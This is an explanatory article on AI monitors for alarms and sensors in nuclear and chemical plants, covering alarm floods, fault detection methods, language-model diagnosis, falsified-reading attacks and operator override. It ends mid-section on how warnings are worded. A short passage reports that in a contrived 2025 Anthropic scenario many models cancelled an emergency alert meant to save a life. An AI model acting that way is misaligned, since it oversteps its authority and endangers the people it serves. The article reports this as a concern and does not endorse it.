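# AI Monitoring of Sensors and Alarms in an Emergency, and When Operators Should Override It

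## Alarms, automatic shutdown and operators in an emergency

An AI monitor is software that learns from data, reads the instruments and alarms of a hazardous facility such as a nuclear reactor or a chemical plant, and reports or acts on what it infers. It works alongside older safeguards: controllers that hold the process steady, alarms with fixed limits, equipment that shuts the plant down automatically, and the control room operators. In an emergency, the operators may have only minutes or seconds to decide whether to follow the AI monitor or override it. Whether they should override it depends a good deal on what the other safeguards are doing at that moment.

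### From a sensor to a shutdown

*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) describes a simulated chemical plant simple enough that a single reading can be traced from start to finish. Its reactor turns isopropanol, an alcohol, into acetone and hydrogen at a pressure of 3.0 bar. A gauge measures the pressure. Once a minute, a controller compares the reading with the target and opens or closes a hydrogen vent to correct any difference, and usually nothing more happens.

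When the controller cannot hold the pressure, the reading crosses a preset limit and an alarm goes off. In a control room, the word "alarm" is reserved for warnings that an operator should respond to. The definition in ISA-18.2, the alarm standard of the International Society of Automation (ISA), refers to an abnormal condition "requiring a timely response". Siemens (2021) quotes this definition and concludes that a condition needing no response should have no alarm. *Why is alarm management an issue?*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), adds that the limit should leave operators enough time to respond before things get worse.

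Stanton and Baber, in *Comparing speech versus text displays for alarm handling*, split an operator's response to an alarm into seven stages: the operator observes the alarm, accepts it, analyses what to do, investigates the cause, corrects the fault, monitors the result and resets the alarm. Accepting an alarm does nothing to the plant. Not every alarm needs all seven stages. They cite a 1991 estimate that as few as one in a hundred alarms in power generation and manufacturing was genuine, the rest being false alarms or messages that only confirmed something.

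If nobody responds in time, or the response fails, the automatic protection system shuts the process down or starts emergency cooling without human action. This separate equipment is meant to bring the plant to a safe state, the condition in which the process can do least harm, usually shut down and cooled. In the simulated reactor, the system cuts the heating and fully opens the vent and a second discharge valve at 4.00 bar. At 4.35 bar it also limits the feed to 40% and stops the plant. These actions stay locked in until the pressure has fallen back and someone resets them.

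The protection system has its own measurements so that it can still act when the controller's gauge is wrong. In one of the faults that Vyas and Mercangöz built into their plant, that gauge reads 1.2 bar too low. The controller closes the vent to bring the reading back up to 3.0 bar, which drives the true pressure toward 4.2 bar. A high-pressure alarm fed by the same gauge would not sound, but the protection system, measuring separately, cuts the heating at 4.00 bar. The protection system can still fail if the valve does not respond properly. If it commands the vent to open fully but the valve moves only a fifth of the way, the vent relieves little pressure.

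After an alarm, operators have a chance to prevent an automatic shutdown. Vyas and Mercangöz ran 20 fault scenarios without intervention by a person or software, and 18 ended in a plant shutdown. Timely action, such as starting a standby pump, could have averted many of these. In four scenarios, where a condenser lost its cooling, none of the single actions they examined would have helped. The plant and its limits are invented, so the proportions do not apply to a real site.

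### Alarm floods

All this assumes that the operator can find the alarm. An alarm flood is a burst of more alarms than an operator can read and act on, commonly defined as more than 10 alarms in 10 minutes for one operator. *Facts at your Fingertips*, a reference sheet from the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, counts the flood as over only when fewer than five new alarms arrive in a ten-minute period. ISA-18.2 recommends that a plant spend less than about 1% of its time in flood, averaged over at least 30 days. EEMUA 191, a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, rates 20 to 100 alarms in 10 minutes after an upset as hard to cope with, and more than 100 as very likely to make the operator abandon the alarm system.

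One percent of a month is about seven hours, so a plant can meet the ISA target and still leave one operator in a flood for most of a shift. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) made this point after a fire killed two brothers at a refinery in Ohio on September 20, 2022. CSB's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) counts 3,712 alarms at one console in the twelve hours before the fire, with as many as 281 in ten minutes. At 6:10 p.m. an alarm warned of high liquid level in a drum that supplied fuel gas to furnaces and boilers. The console received 55 alarms over the next seven minutes before an operator radioed the crew outside. The most frequent alarm in the last hour before the fire was for high flow in the line feeding the drum, a clue to where the liquid was coming from. It went off 22 times in one minute, but the investigators found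 no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it.

The CSB asked ISA to set targets for individual alarm floods. According to the CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2025), ISA replied that it intends to do so, but the recommendation was still open in May 2025.

One fault can set off many alarms, partly because several instruments measure the same event. A pump that stops unexpectedly can trigger pump-failure, low-flow and low-pressure alarms, according to Chemical Engineering. The fault's effects can also spread through the plant. In the simulated process of *LMT* (2026), a method for tracing causes in alarm records, a feed problem triggers alarms in the reactor, then in the distillation column, and finally in the safety equipment. The order is regular enough that *A Framework for Plant Topology Extraction Using Process Mining and Alarm Data* (2020) uses alarm records to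 model the path a fault takes through a plant. Some alarms also chatter, switching on and off as a reading hovers around its limit. At the Ohio refinery, six alarms out of 203 accounted for nearly half the alarm count in the last 75 minutes.

A successful shutdown also sets off alarms. Designers set most alarm limits for a running plant, so a pump that has correctly stopped shows an abnormally low flow. *Alarm Management* (2022), a bulletin from the US National Institutes of Health, attributes this mismatch to fixed alarm settings on equipment that has several normal states. In *Report for 2.2.1 Task 5*, Langstrand, McDonald and Nguyen (2020) measured the effect on a reactor simulator. When they triggered a reactor shutdown and an emergency injection of coolant with no fault behind either, 105 alarms appeared. A simulated small coolant leak that led to the same automatic actions also produced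 105 alarms, but a program that had learned the pattern of an ordinary shutdown marked 36 of them as unexpected, and those pointed towards the leak. Such sorting matters more in digital control rooms, where Langstrand and colleagues put the load after a reactor shutdown at 150 to 200 alarms, all on one screen, compared with 20 to 30 in older control rooms.

### Where AI can sit

*AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026) describes the jobs besides sorting alarms that AI could do in nuclear plants. Bye starts from the control loop, which he defines as everything that directly affects the state of the plant in real time, including the operators, and asks what an AI would do at each point in it.

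The innermost place for AI is routine control, such as keeping the level of a tank steady. Bye mentions a learned controller from the chemical industry that did this where a conventional controller could not. He considers such a use tolerable if the software has few inputs and outputs, because engineers can then test it across its whole intended use, and the protection system is still there if it fails. Putting AI into the protection system removes that backstop. Engineers secure these systems with diverse equipment, analogue backups and formal proofs, and the nuclear industry has been wary of using even ordinary digital electronics in them. Bye judges the field unready for AI in protection systems, though he leaves room for designs in which AI runs alongside the traditional equipment and the safety case rests entirely on that equipment.

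The third place for AI is between the alarms and the operator, where software might filter large numbers of alarms, suggest a diagnosis or guide the crew through a procedure. Confining the AI to a limited role helps less here, because its output influences the operator's judgement. Bye asks whether such a system would always have to be right, and whether operators would believe it when it was wrong or doubt it when it was right. He also describes an AI that bypasses the control room and acts on the plant directly, with operators able to interrupt it. He might accept that for a small, remote reactor, where the worst accident would be tolerable, but he expects ordinary plants to continue to need some form of human oversight.

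Maintenance is outside the control loop, so engineers who use AI to check instrument calibration have time to examine its advice and don't need to override it in a hurry. But a maintenance mistake may have no effect until an emergency, and a system built to search old incident reports becomes part of the control loop once someone uses it to advise the control room.

Bye's paper is a specialist's argument and reports no experiment. Its strongest point is that a developer may be pleased with answers that are right 94% of the time, while nuclear process control works with failure rates nearer one in a million. Independent protection matters so much because an advisory system backed by it does not have to achieve that failure rate alone. The language-model software that Vyas and Mercangöz tested both diagnoses faults and issues commands, but it cannot change the protection system's limits or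 block its actions, including a necessary shutdown. Its commands may still cause an unnecessary shutdown.

### Four stages of automation

Two systems in the same place may do very different amounts of the work. The usual terms for describing this come from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which distinguishes four functions that a machine can take over to varying degrees: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying the action out. Software that collects readings on one screen performs the first function. Inferring a leak from those readings is the second, recommending a shutdown is the third, and closing the valves is the fourth.

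People handling an alarm go through much the same steps, which *The Psychology Behind Alarm Response*, an article from the consultancy Human Reliability, lists as identifying, diagnosing, deciding and executing. Automation at any step therefore takes over work the operator would otherwise have done, and Parasuraman and colleagues stress that this changes human work and does not merely replace it. An operator who receives a finished diagnosis has to check it without having gone through the steps that led to it. If the software also acts, the operator may start checking only after the valves have moved.

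The model is more useful as a vocabulary than for making predictions. In a reply to the human-factors researcher Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree that models of this type may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the models' predictions have often failed to match what happens in real settings.

### Kinds and directions of override

An operator can override the system in four ways. The operator can dismiss a warning and carry on as before. Rejecting a diagnosis is narrower, since the operator may still agree that something is wrong. The operator can also stop or reverse an automatic action already under way, often with little time to find out why it started. Switching the system off goes furthest, because it also removes every later warning, including the correct ones.

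An operator who shuts the plant down because of a smell or an odd noise while the AI monitor is silent has no machine judgement to override. The monitor may be silent because all is well or because it has missed the fault, and it gives no reason that the operator could check.

The direction of an override matters at least as much for safety as its kind. Some overrides move the plant towards the safe state, as when the software diagnoses a faulty gauge and the operator shuts down anyway. Others move the plant away from the safe state or keep it from getting there, as when the operator dismisses a leak warning and continues at full power, or turns off emergency cooling that started automatically. A mistaken override towards the safe state usually leads to lost production and a restart, while one in the other direction can destroy the plant. Restarts also carry some risk. At the Ohio refinery,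 the console averaged 31 alarms an hour in July 2022, a start-up month, compared with 5 to 8 in the first three months of the year.

Accident investigators have repeatedly faulted crews for not putting the plant into a safe state. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, on a 1994 accident in Wales, lists an excessive number of alarms, a valve that was shut while the control system showed it open, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. In the Ohio case, the CSB concluded that shutting the unit down, or circulating its contents without new feed, would likely have let the staff cope with the flood and find the valve they needed to close. These judgements were made in hindsight, and accident investigators do not see the shutdowns that turned out to be needless.

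The safe action is also not always obvious. In the reactor described by Vyas and Mercangöz, the protection system deliberately keeps the feed flowing at the first limit because the incoming liquid absorbs heat, even though cutting the feed looks like the cautious response to rising pressure.

### A falling pressure reading

Suppose a closed loop of water carries heat away from a plant's reactor, and the pressure reading in the loop starts to fall. Either water is leaking out or the gauge is failing. The reading will set off a low-pressure alarm if it falls to a first limit. If it falls to a second, lower limit, the automatic protection system will shut down the reactor and start emergency cooling, provided that the system's own gauges also show the fall. An AI monitor reads the loop's instruments together and may report a leak, a failing gauge or nothing before the reading reaches either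 limit.

If the AI reports a leak and the operators dismiss the warning, they keep the plant running instead of putting it in the safe state, shutdown. That is right if the gauge is faulty but dangerous if the gauge is working. If the AI reports a failing gauge and they shut down anyway, they override it towards the safe state, and the worst likely result is a lost day of production. If the AI reports nothing, they have to rely on the falling gauge reading and whatever else they can find out.

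Operators need an independent indication, meaning evidence from an instrument or a person that does not depend on the data the AI monitor used. A real leak leaves traces elsewhere. In the simulated leak of Langstrand and colleagues, the early unexpected alarms directed attention to the pressurizer, the tank that keeps a reactor's coolant under pressure, and later ones showed humidity rising in the containment building. A failing gauge would cause neither. A second gauge on the same loop also helps, though when the two readings differ, operators must still work out which is wrong. In the Ohio refinery's fuel-gas drum, one level gauge read 100% and another about 65%, both during an upset in 2019 and on the day of the fire, and the higher reading was the right one.

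Each such check takes time, and if the leak is real, the loop is losing water while the operators check. The amount of checking they can do depends on the time margin, which is the time left before harm minus the time they need to decide and act.

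## How an AI monitor detects and diagnoses a fault, and how well it does in tests

An AI monitor on a cooling loop has to distinguish a significant fall in the pressure reading from the gauge's normal fluctuations, then determine whether the fault is in the loop or the gauge. Most monitors estimate what a gauge should read, subtract the actual reading, and give a warning if the difference persists. Diagnosis then starts from the pattern of these differences across many instruments, or from the alarms that have gone off.

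### Predicting what a gauge should read

The simplest check compares instruments that measure the same thing. If two pressure gauges on one loop differ by more than their noise, a third would usually show which is wrong. Plants rarely install three of every instrument, so monitors also compare instruments that measure different but related things. At Purdue University's small research reactor, the position of a control rod should change only while the rod is moving. *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework* (Dahm, Theos and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a rule that flags the data as faulty if the position reading jumps by more than 0.7 cm from one second to the next and a separate signal does not show the rod moving in that direction. The software acts only after the readings break the rule twice in a row.

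Engineers can write only a limited number of these rules, and some relationships in the Purdue data varied too much to be described by a rule. A learned model can pick up relationships that nobody has written down. Dahm and colleagues used a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from one moment to the next. It takes the last 30 seconds of eight signals and predicts the neutron count, a measure of reactor power, five seconds ahead. They trained it only on data from normal operation, so it didn't need examples of faults, which are rare at a well-run reactor.

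Another kind of network, the autoencoder, compresses all the readings into a smaller set of numbers and then rebuilds them. After training on normal data, it rebuilds normal readings well and abnormal ones badly, so a large rebuilding error suggests that something is wrong. The error doesn't reliably show which sensor is at fault, because all the readings are compressed together and the error from a bad one can spread to healthy sensors. Vasili, Dahm and Chatzidakis (2025), in *Explainable Unsupervised Multi-Anomaly Detection and Temporal Localization in Nuclear Times Series Data*, addressed this problem using four radiation detectors at the same reactor. They added weights that show which detector, and which seconds, contributed most to the abnormal pattern. The method identified the faulty detectors and how long the fault lasted in tests with drifts, spikes and overlapping faults. However,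 the test was an easy one, since it used only four detectors of one kind and the reactor records more than 2,000 signals.

The meaning of a gap between a predicted and an actual reading depends on which readings the monitor used to make the prediction. Suppose the monitor on the cooling loop predicts the first pressure gauge's reading from the second's. If the first gauge is failing, the second gauge's reading and the prediction stay the same, so a gap opens. If the loop is leaking, both readings drop together and the gap stays near zero. A monitor that made only this comparison would detect bad gauges but miss leaks. To detect a leak, it also needs a prediction based on readings that the leak doesn't lower, such as pump speed and water temperature.

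### How long a difference must last

One low reading proves little, because every gauge is noisy. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald devised a test, the sequential probability ratio test, that reaches a verdict with as few readings as possible. It weighs two explanations against each other: that the gauge is on average where the prediction puts it, and that it is low by some amount *d*, which engineers choose in advance. After each reading, the software works out how much more probable that reading would be under the second explanation than under the first. It takes the logarithm of that ratio and adds it to a running score. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation *s*, a reading that lies *r* below its prediction changes the score by

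(*d* / *s*²) × (*r* − *d*/2)

The monitor sends a warning when the score rises above ln((1 − *b*)/*a*), where *a* is the false-alarm rate and *b* the miss rate that the engineers will accept. If the score falls below ln(*b*/(1 − *a*)), the monitor treats the gauge as working and restarts the test from zero.

In an example for the cooling loop, the noise is 0.1 bar, the suspected drop is 0.2 bar, the false-alarm rate is 0.001 and the miss rate is 0.01. The formula becomes 20 × (*r* − 0.1). A reading 0.2 bar low adds 2.0 to the score, and a reading exactly as predicted subtracts 2.0. A reading 0.1 bar low fits both explanations equally well, so the score stays the same. The upper limit is ln 990, or about 6.9, and the lower limit is about −4.6. Readings that are each 0.2 bar low take the score to 2.0, 4.0, 6.0 and then 8.0, so the warning comes at the fourth. Three readings exactly as predicted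 take the score to −6.0, which is past the lower limit, so the test finds no fault in the gauge. Real readings scatter, so a true drop may take two readings or eight to confirm, but the average is about four.

That is faster than the alternatives. A fixed limit on single readings would have to be 0.31 bar below the prediction to give the same false-alarm rate, and each reading would then have only about a 14% chance of detecting a 0.2 bar drop. A test that averages a fixed number of readings would need eight to match both error rates.

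The false-alarm rate applies to each round of the test. At one reading a minute and about three readings a round, a healthy gauge goes through roughly 480 rounds a day, so a rate of 0.001 allows a false alarm about every two days. A hundred such gauges would produce about fifty false alarms a day. Cutting the rate to 0.0001 reduces that to about five, but it also raises the upper limit to 9.2, which the low readings pass one minute later, at the fifth reading instead of the fourth. The extra minute is worth waiting unless the time margin is only a few minutes. How much an operator should trust any one warning also depends on how rare leaks are.

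The arithmetic assumes that the noise in each reading is independent of the noise in the previous one. If a gauge tends to read low for several minutes at a time, the test counts the same error repeatedly as new evidence. The arithmetic also assumes that the pressure drop is about as large as the engineers planned for. A leak that has lowered the pressure by only 0.05 bar lowers the score by 1.0 per reading on average, so the test keeps finding no leak in the loop until the pressure falls further.

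Dahm and colleagues tested for persistence more simply, using two running averages of the difference. On a scale where the highest reading in the training data is 1, the monitor flags an average difference above 0.07 over the last five seconds or above 0.04 over the last sixty. The short average responds quickly to a large difference, and the long one picks up smaller differences after a delay. On data that the group had deliberately falsified, judging each second separately gave the right result for 66% to 77% of the seconds, depending on the threshold. Using the two averages together gave the right result for 93%.

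### From a difference to a cause

The operator can tell from a persistent difference that something is wrong, but often little about what it is. When a fault has already set off many alarms, the software can remove repeats from alarms that switch on and off, group alarms that arrive close together from connected equipment, and list each group as one event with the earliest alarm first. This shortens the list considerably, but two unrelated faults in the same minute may end up in one group. The earliest alarm is also not always the nearest to the cause, since some alarm limits are much closer to normal operation than others.

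If the plant has kept records of past alarm floods and their causes, software can compare the current flood with them. The same fault rarely sets off the same alarms in the same order, so engineers have borrowed methods that geneticists use to align DNA. These methods add points for alarms that appear in the same order and deduct points for gaps. Suppose a past leak produced low pressure, low tank level, high humidity and a pump stop, and the current flood so far consists of low pressure, high humidity and a pump stop. With one point for each match and half a point off for the gap, the current flood scores 2.5 out of 4. Early in a flood, when operators most need an answer, the first few alarms may fit several past floods equally well. The records also won't include an accident that the plant has never had and nobody has simulated.

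Bye notes that operators, too, often read alarms as a pattern to get an overview of the plant. He thinks language models might help with this, although he describes no method.

A physics-based model is built from knowledge of how the plant works, so it can diagnose a fault that has never happened there, provided that engineers have included that fault in the model. Dave, Nguyen and Vilim (2024), in *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems*, demonstrated one such program, PRO-AID, at Argonne National Laboratory on equipment that purifies liquid sodium. PRO-AID contains equations that must hold when the equipment is healthy. For example, the heat given up by the hot sodium in a heat exchanger must equal the heat taken up by the cold sodium. The program puts the sensor readings into each equation and checks whether the two sides agree. Where a measurement is missing,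 it uses a "virtual sensor", which calculates the value from other readings and the conservation laws, so errors in those readings can make the calculated value wrong too.

Each equation depends on particular sensors and components, so each fault upsets a particular set of equations. In the test, the facility's operators added 10 °C to the output of one thermocouple. About a minute later, five of the program's checks failed. Of the nine listed faults, only a fault in that thermocouple would have caused exactly those five to fail. The delay came from the statistical test that keeps noise from triggering a check.

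The same logic would separate the two explanations for the falling pressure reading. A bad gauge causes errors in every equation that includes it and no others. A leak leaves the two gauges in agreement, but the water entering the loop no longer balances the water still in it. The method requires engineers to build and fit a model of each component. A fault missing from their list has no pattern to match, and two faults at once can produce a pattern that matches neither. Dave and colleagues report only one fault, a sudden and sizeable error in one sensor, which is a convenient case for the method. The test shows that the reasoning works on real equipment but provides little evidence of how often it would.

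### Language models as diagnosticians

Dave and colleagues connected GPT-4, then a leading language model, to PRO-AID. Because language models can state falsehoods with confidence, they left the diagnosis to the physics program. GPT-4 received the diagnosis, the list of failed checks and the sensors behind each one, and put these into words. An operator could ask follow-up questions. When asked why it had ruled out the other faults, the software correctly answered that they would have caused a different set of checks to fail.

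GPT-4 did less well when it interpreted raw statistics. For a healthy thermocouple near the faulty one, it wrote that the readings were becoming less consistent and their average was rising, but concluded that the sensor was operating normally. The conclusion was right, but an operator who checked it against the stated reasons might well have rejected it. The paper does not report how often the explanations were sound.

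Researchers have since given language models a larger part in the diagnosis. In *Complex System Diagnostics Using a Knowledge Graph-Informed and Large Language Model-Enhanced Framework*, Marandi, Hu and Modarres (2025) still have the model work from an engineered map of what each part of a system does and which functions depend on it. The model decides which diagnostic tool to run on that map. In a case study of an auxiliary feedwater system, they report over 90% accuracy in "key elements" of the task. This measures whether the software handled the questions properly, not whether it can find faults in a running plant.

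The reactor testbed in *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) relies more on the model. When an operator types a question, the software adds the current temperatures, pressures, flows and control rod position, and sends everything to a language model. In one sample question, the operator asks the model to "advise if it is safe to increase reactor power". The model answers from the readings without a physics program, so any check on the answer has to come from the operator.

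Language models are not well suited to reading raw numbers. In *Exploring LLM-based Frameworks for Fault Diagnosis*, Lee, Vidyaratne and colleagues (2025) had them detect and classify faults directly from sensor data. The models did best when given summary statistics instead of raw readings, and several models with specialised instructions classified faults more sensitively than a single model. The models also struggled to adjust their predictions over repeated fault cycles, even though they wrote detailed justifications throughout. These results favour Argonne's approach, in which numerical software finds the fault and a language model explains it.

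Another worry is that a language model with control over alarms might cancel one that is needed. In a contrived scenario that the AI company Anthropic published in 2025, many models cancelled an emergency alert meant to save a person's life.

### Detection in real and simulated plants

Monitors often score well in simulation, but it is more useful to know how they perform on a real plant at a false-alarm rate that a control room could tolerate. In *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, Blakely (2026) tested 11 detectors on data from a simulated chemical plant with 53 signals and a real sodium test loop with 143. He took recordings of normal operation and added disturbances like those a cyberattacker might cause. The disturbances were large enough to stand out from normal operation but stayed within ordinary alarm limits. He allowed each detector to flag at most 0.1%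 of normal readings, which is about three false alarms a day at one decision every 30 seconds (2,880 a day).

The detectors included classical statistical methods and neural networks, both of which learn from data. The best-known classical method, principal component analysis, learns how the readings normally vary together and then measures how far a new set of readings departs from that pattern. The table gives the share of disturbed readings that the best detector of each kind flagged, for the seven disturbances that Blakely could apply to both plants.

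| Disturbance | Real loop: classical | Real loop: neural | Simulated plant: classical | Simulated plant: neural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow sensor drift with dropouts | 100% | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| Sensors losing precision and growing noisier | 100% | 0% | 100% | 79% |
| Related readings shifted together | 100% | 2% | 100% | 41% |
| Control loop driven towards instability | 100% | 1% | 100% | 90% |
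| Small setpoint changes that resemble an operator's | 100% | 12% | 100% | 1% |
| Artificial oscillation in flow | 6% | 1% | 100% | 34% |
| Earlier readings replayed in place of live ones | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In simulation, the neural networks caught most of the instability and nearly all of the drift, but on the real loop they caught almost none of either. The classical methods' performance fell far less, although they too missed almost all of the flow oscillation. A monitor's simulator score could therefore badly mislead an engineer about how many faults it would catch on real equipment. The detectors' ranking carried over somewhat better, but Blakely claims only a positive association, not a statistically significant one.

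The classical columns slightly overstate how well those methods perform, because they show the best of four classical detectors for each disturbance, against the best of two neural ones. A plant that installed a single detector would not get all of those results. One classical method, change-point detection, measures how fast readings change. A stuck sensor's readings don't change, so this method ranked stuck sensors as less suspicious than healthy ones, while principal component analysis separated the two perfectly. Two simple detectors that measure different things may be a better choice than one elaborate detector.

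The comparison also can't show that simulation caused the gap. The two plants differ in many other ways, and Blakely tested the detectors on periods that were also in their training data, which may affect neural networks more than simpler methods. Still, an earlier benchmark found a gap in the same direction. According to Blakely, Hartung and colleagues ran thirty methods, most of them deep neural networks, on the same simulated chemical plant and on two pilot plants, with ordinary process faults instead of attacks. Scores on the real data were far below those usually published for the simulator, and no method was consistently best.

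Operators may also change a plant's production rate or product mix, and a monitor trained before the change may then flag normal readings as faults. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection through Mass Repulsing Optimal Transport* (2025) uses simulations of the same chemical plant in several operating modes, and warns that a detector trained in one mode is not guaranteed to work in another.

### Falsified readings

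A falsified reading is harder to catch than a broken sensor because someone has chosen it to look normal. Dahm and colleagues tested a dangerous case, in which the console shows operators that the reactor has shut down while it is still at high power. They spliced readings from real shutdowns into recordings of normal operation at Purdue. The simplest attack replaced only the neutron count. The most thorough replaced five signals, including the positions of all three control rods, and left unchanged only the signals that show whether a rod is moving.

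The monitor classified 93% of the seconds in these recordings correctly, but about two-thirds of those seconds were genuine, and it flagged only about 81% of the falsified ones. Most of the seconds it missed were at the start, when the false data still resembled the true data. Once the false power reading began to drop, the monitor detected the attack every time. This matters more to an operator than either percentage, because a few seconds of delay are tolerable if the reactor is steady and the warning comes.

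During normal operation, the monitor wrongly flagged a fault in about 0.8% of the seconds, eight times the rate that Blakely allowed. That is around 46 seconds over a typical run of an hour and a half, though some of those seconds may be grouped together and count as one interruption. The monitor coped well with events that only resemble faults, flagging fewer than 1% of the seconds in nine rapid power changes and in eleven genuine emergency shutdowns.

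Blakely's detectors caught no replayed readings, and the results probably differ because the attackers replayed different kinds of readings. When a plant has been steady all day, readings from an hour ago are almost the same as the true ones. They do no harm until the plant changes, and then they hide the change. The false shutdown at Purdue contradicted the signals that the attacker had left alone, and the monitor used that contradiction to detect the attack. If the attacker had replaced every signal consistently, the monitor would have had no true signals to compare with the false ones.

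The Purdue monitor receives the same data as the operators. If it reports that the readings are false, the operators cannot check this by looking at the console again. They need an independent indication from outside the network, which in the cooling loop might be a local dial gauge that someone walks over to read.

*Neuromorphic Continual Learning for Sequential Deployment of Nuclear Plant Monitoring Systems* (2026) cites earlier work in which a learned monitor on a reactor simulator detected cyberattacks before the automatic protection system activated. A warning that early might let a crew avoid a shutdown, and one that comes after the shutdown can still help them understand why it happened.

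### Unfamiliar events

A monitor trained only on normal data can flag an unfamiliar event, because it flags anything that isn't normal, but it can't name the event. A classifier trained on labelled examples of faults can name those faults, but a basic one always picks one of its existing labels. If its only labels are "leak" and "pump failure" and a valve breaks, it will report a leak or a pump failure, possibly with a high confidence score.

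The remedy is to let the classifier answer "unknown". *Physics-Informed Graph Learning with Uncertainty Awareness for Open-Set Domain Generalization* (2026) tests two conditions for doing this on faults in machine bearings. The software measures how far a new case lies from the typical example of each known fault. It answers "unknown" if the nearest example is more than three standard deviations away, or if the distance to the nearest divided by the distance to the second nearest is above a strict limit of 0.3. For example, a case at distance 1 from "leak" and 5 from "pump failure" has a ratio of 0.2, so it can count as a leak. At distances of 3 and 5, the ratio is 0.6, so the software answers "unknown".

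This can work very well on a narrow task. *Adaptive Unknown Fault Detection and Few-Shot Continual Learning for Condition Monitoring* (2026) describes a test of monitoring software for ultrasonic metal welding. The researchers kept every example of a damaged tool out of the training data. The software flagged all the welds made with the damaged tool as unknown and classified 94% of the familiar conditions correctly. But a welding machine repeats one short operation, and the researchers knew what the unfamiliar condition would be when they designed the test. In a reactor or a chemical plant, an unfamiliar event may unfold over hours and involve several systems, and the operators' actions change the readings during the event.

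The evidence for reactors is thinner. Vasili and colleagues describe earlier work in which an autoencoder trained on simulated accidents could distinguish those accidents from ones it had not trained on. This is the right ability to test, but the new accidents also came from a simulator, so they were limited to what its developers had imagined.

An answer of "unknown" is still useful to an operator. It is a reason not to rely on the software for the cause and to consider moving to the safe state, which often doesn't require knowing the cause.

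### The reactor operator examination

A language model that advises reactor operators should know at least as much as they do. In *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026) tested this with a multiple-choice exam on components, reactor theory and thermodynamics that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) used to set for trainee operators. Candidates needed 80% to pass, with no rounding up. The researchers used all 14 exams from the March sittings of 2015 to 2021, seven for each of the two main US reactor types, which gave them 697 usable questions.

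They chose Gemma 4, an openly available 31-billion-parameter model, because many plants may not send their data to an outside company and would need to run the model on their own computer. As supplied, it answered 51.94% of the questions correctly and passed none of the 14 papers. The researchers then trained it on 3,577 other questions from the NRC's question banks, with worked explanations written by a larger model, and let it look up passages in official handbooks. That version answered 79.77% correctly and passed 8 papers. The researchers say nobody would call a person with that record reliably qualified. They did not test the larger commercial systems, so the result does not show the best that language models can do.

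The results behind the average were uneven. Training and look-up together raised the score on text questions from 47% to 83%, but the score on questions with a diagram slipped from 71% to 68%. Diagrams of pipes and instruments are a large part of what operators work with. On one 2015 test paper, the original model did slightly worse than on other papers for the same reactor type, but the trained model fell 11 points below its own average. This suggests that the training questions did not adequately cover some of that paper's topics. Hwang and colleagues warn that an assistant with such a gap would sound just as confident on those topics.

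The paper also omits much of what matters in an emergency, including emergency operating procedures and the rules of a particular plant. A trainee who passed it still had to take a site-specific written examination and an operating test. A good score shows that a model knows why pressure and temperature rise together, but not that it would know how to respond.

Bye contrasts answers that are right 94% of the time with failure rates near one in a million. The error rates in these tests were far higher than one in a million. The best version of Gemma 4 was wrong on about one question in five, and the welding software on about one familiar case in seventeen. The comparison is a little unfair, since a wrong answer to an exam question is not a failure of the plant. But with 697 questions in Hwang and colleagues' test and one fault in Dave and colleagues', the tests were also far too small to support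 a claim of one failure in a million. At the usual 95% confidence, that would take about three million independent trials without a failure.

Bye also says that engineers can to some extent confirm that an ordinary machine learning model gives the same output for the same input, whereas language models may invent things. Repeatable output makes software easier to examine but doesn't make it correct, and language models can produce it too. Hwang and colleagues set their model to always select the most probable next word, which made its answers, including its mistakes, repeatable.

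### What tests on recorded data leave out

Almost none of this evidence comes from an emergency. Blakely divided the record of the real sodium loop into 2,796 segments, of which 96.4% showed steady operation and none showed a start-up, a shutdown or a plant in trouble. His disturbances changed only the recorded data, so nothing else in the plant reacted to them. In a real emergency, pumps stop, valves close and automatic controllers adjust the plant, so the monitor's readings reflect both the fault and the plant's response. Heat, steam or a loss of power may also disable several sensors at once, and a monitor that checks each sensor against the others needs most of them to be right.

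High scores in normal conditions are weak evidence of how well an AI will perform during a fault. Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Physical AI Toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, trained a small language model to control power in a simulated reactor. With enough training examples, it came within 1% of the target in 92% of runs. They say the result does not yet cover abnormal operation or sensor faults, the conditions in which an operator would most want to know whether to override the model.

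Muhlheim, Ramuhalli and colleagues (2023) found in *Status Report on Regulatory Criteria Applicable to the Use of Artificial Intelligence* that nuclear power plants used AI only for purposes unrelated to safety, so experience in plants had not filled the gap by the autumn of 2023. Even wide use would provide few examples of serious accidents, because they are rare. Developers therefore have to simulate or invent the faults they test on, and a monitor's score depends partly on how well they choose those faults.

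The tests also leave out the operator. Blakely and the Purdue group counted how many individual readings a monitor classified correctly. But a monitor that flags only one disturbed reading in ten may still alert the crew, if that flag comes early and somebody notices it. Flagging every disturbed reading may achieve nothing if the warning is the two-hundredth line on a screen full of alarms, or if the crew has stopped believing the monitor after a week of false ones. Whether operators notice a warning, understand it and still have time to act depends a great deal on how it reaches them.

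## How warnings are reported to operators, and experiments on their form

*Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* explains that an alarm's sound interrupts the operator's concentration and makes them look for the flashing light that goes with it. In an emergency, the operator may have time to read only the message beside that light.

### What a message should contain

Suppose the pressure in the cooling loop has dropped from 12.0 to 11.6 bar in eight minutes, and the automatic protection system will shut the reactor down at 11.0 bar. A poor message from the AI monitor would be:

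> ANOMALY: COOLING LOOP. SCORE 0.87. CHECK SYSTEM.

The operator can't tell from this which reading is abnormal, or whether 0.87 is a probability. "Check system" could refer to the loop or to the monitor. A better message would be:

> PROBABLE LEAK IN COOLING LOOP
> Pressure down 0.4 bar in 8 minutes on both gauges. Tank level also falling.
> Less likely: the water is cooling and shrinking (but its temperature is steady), or both gauges are failing.
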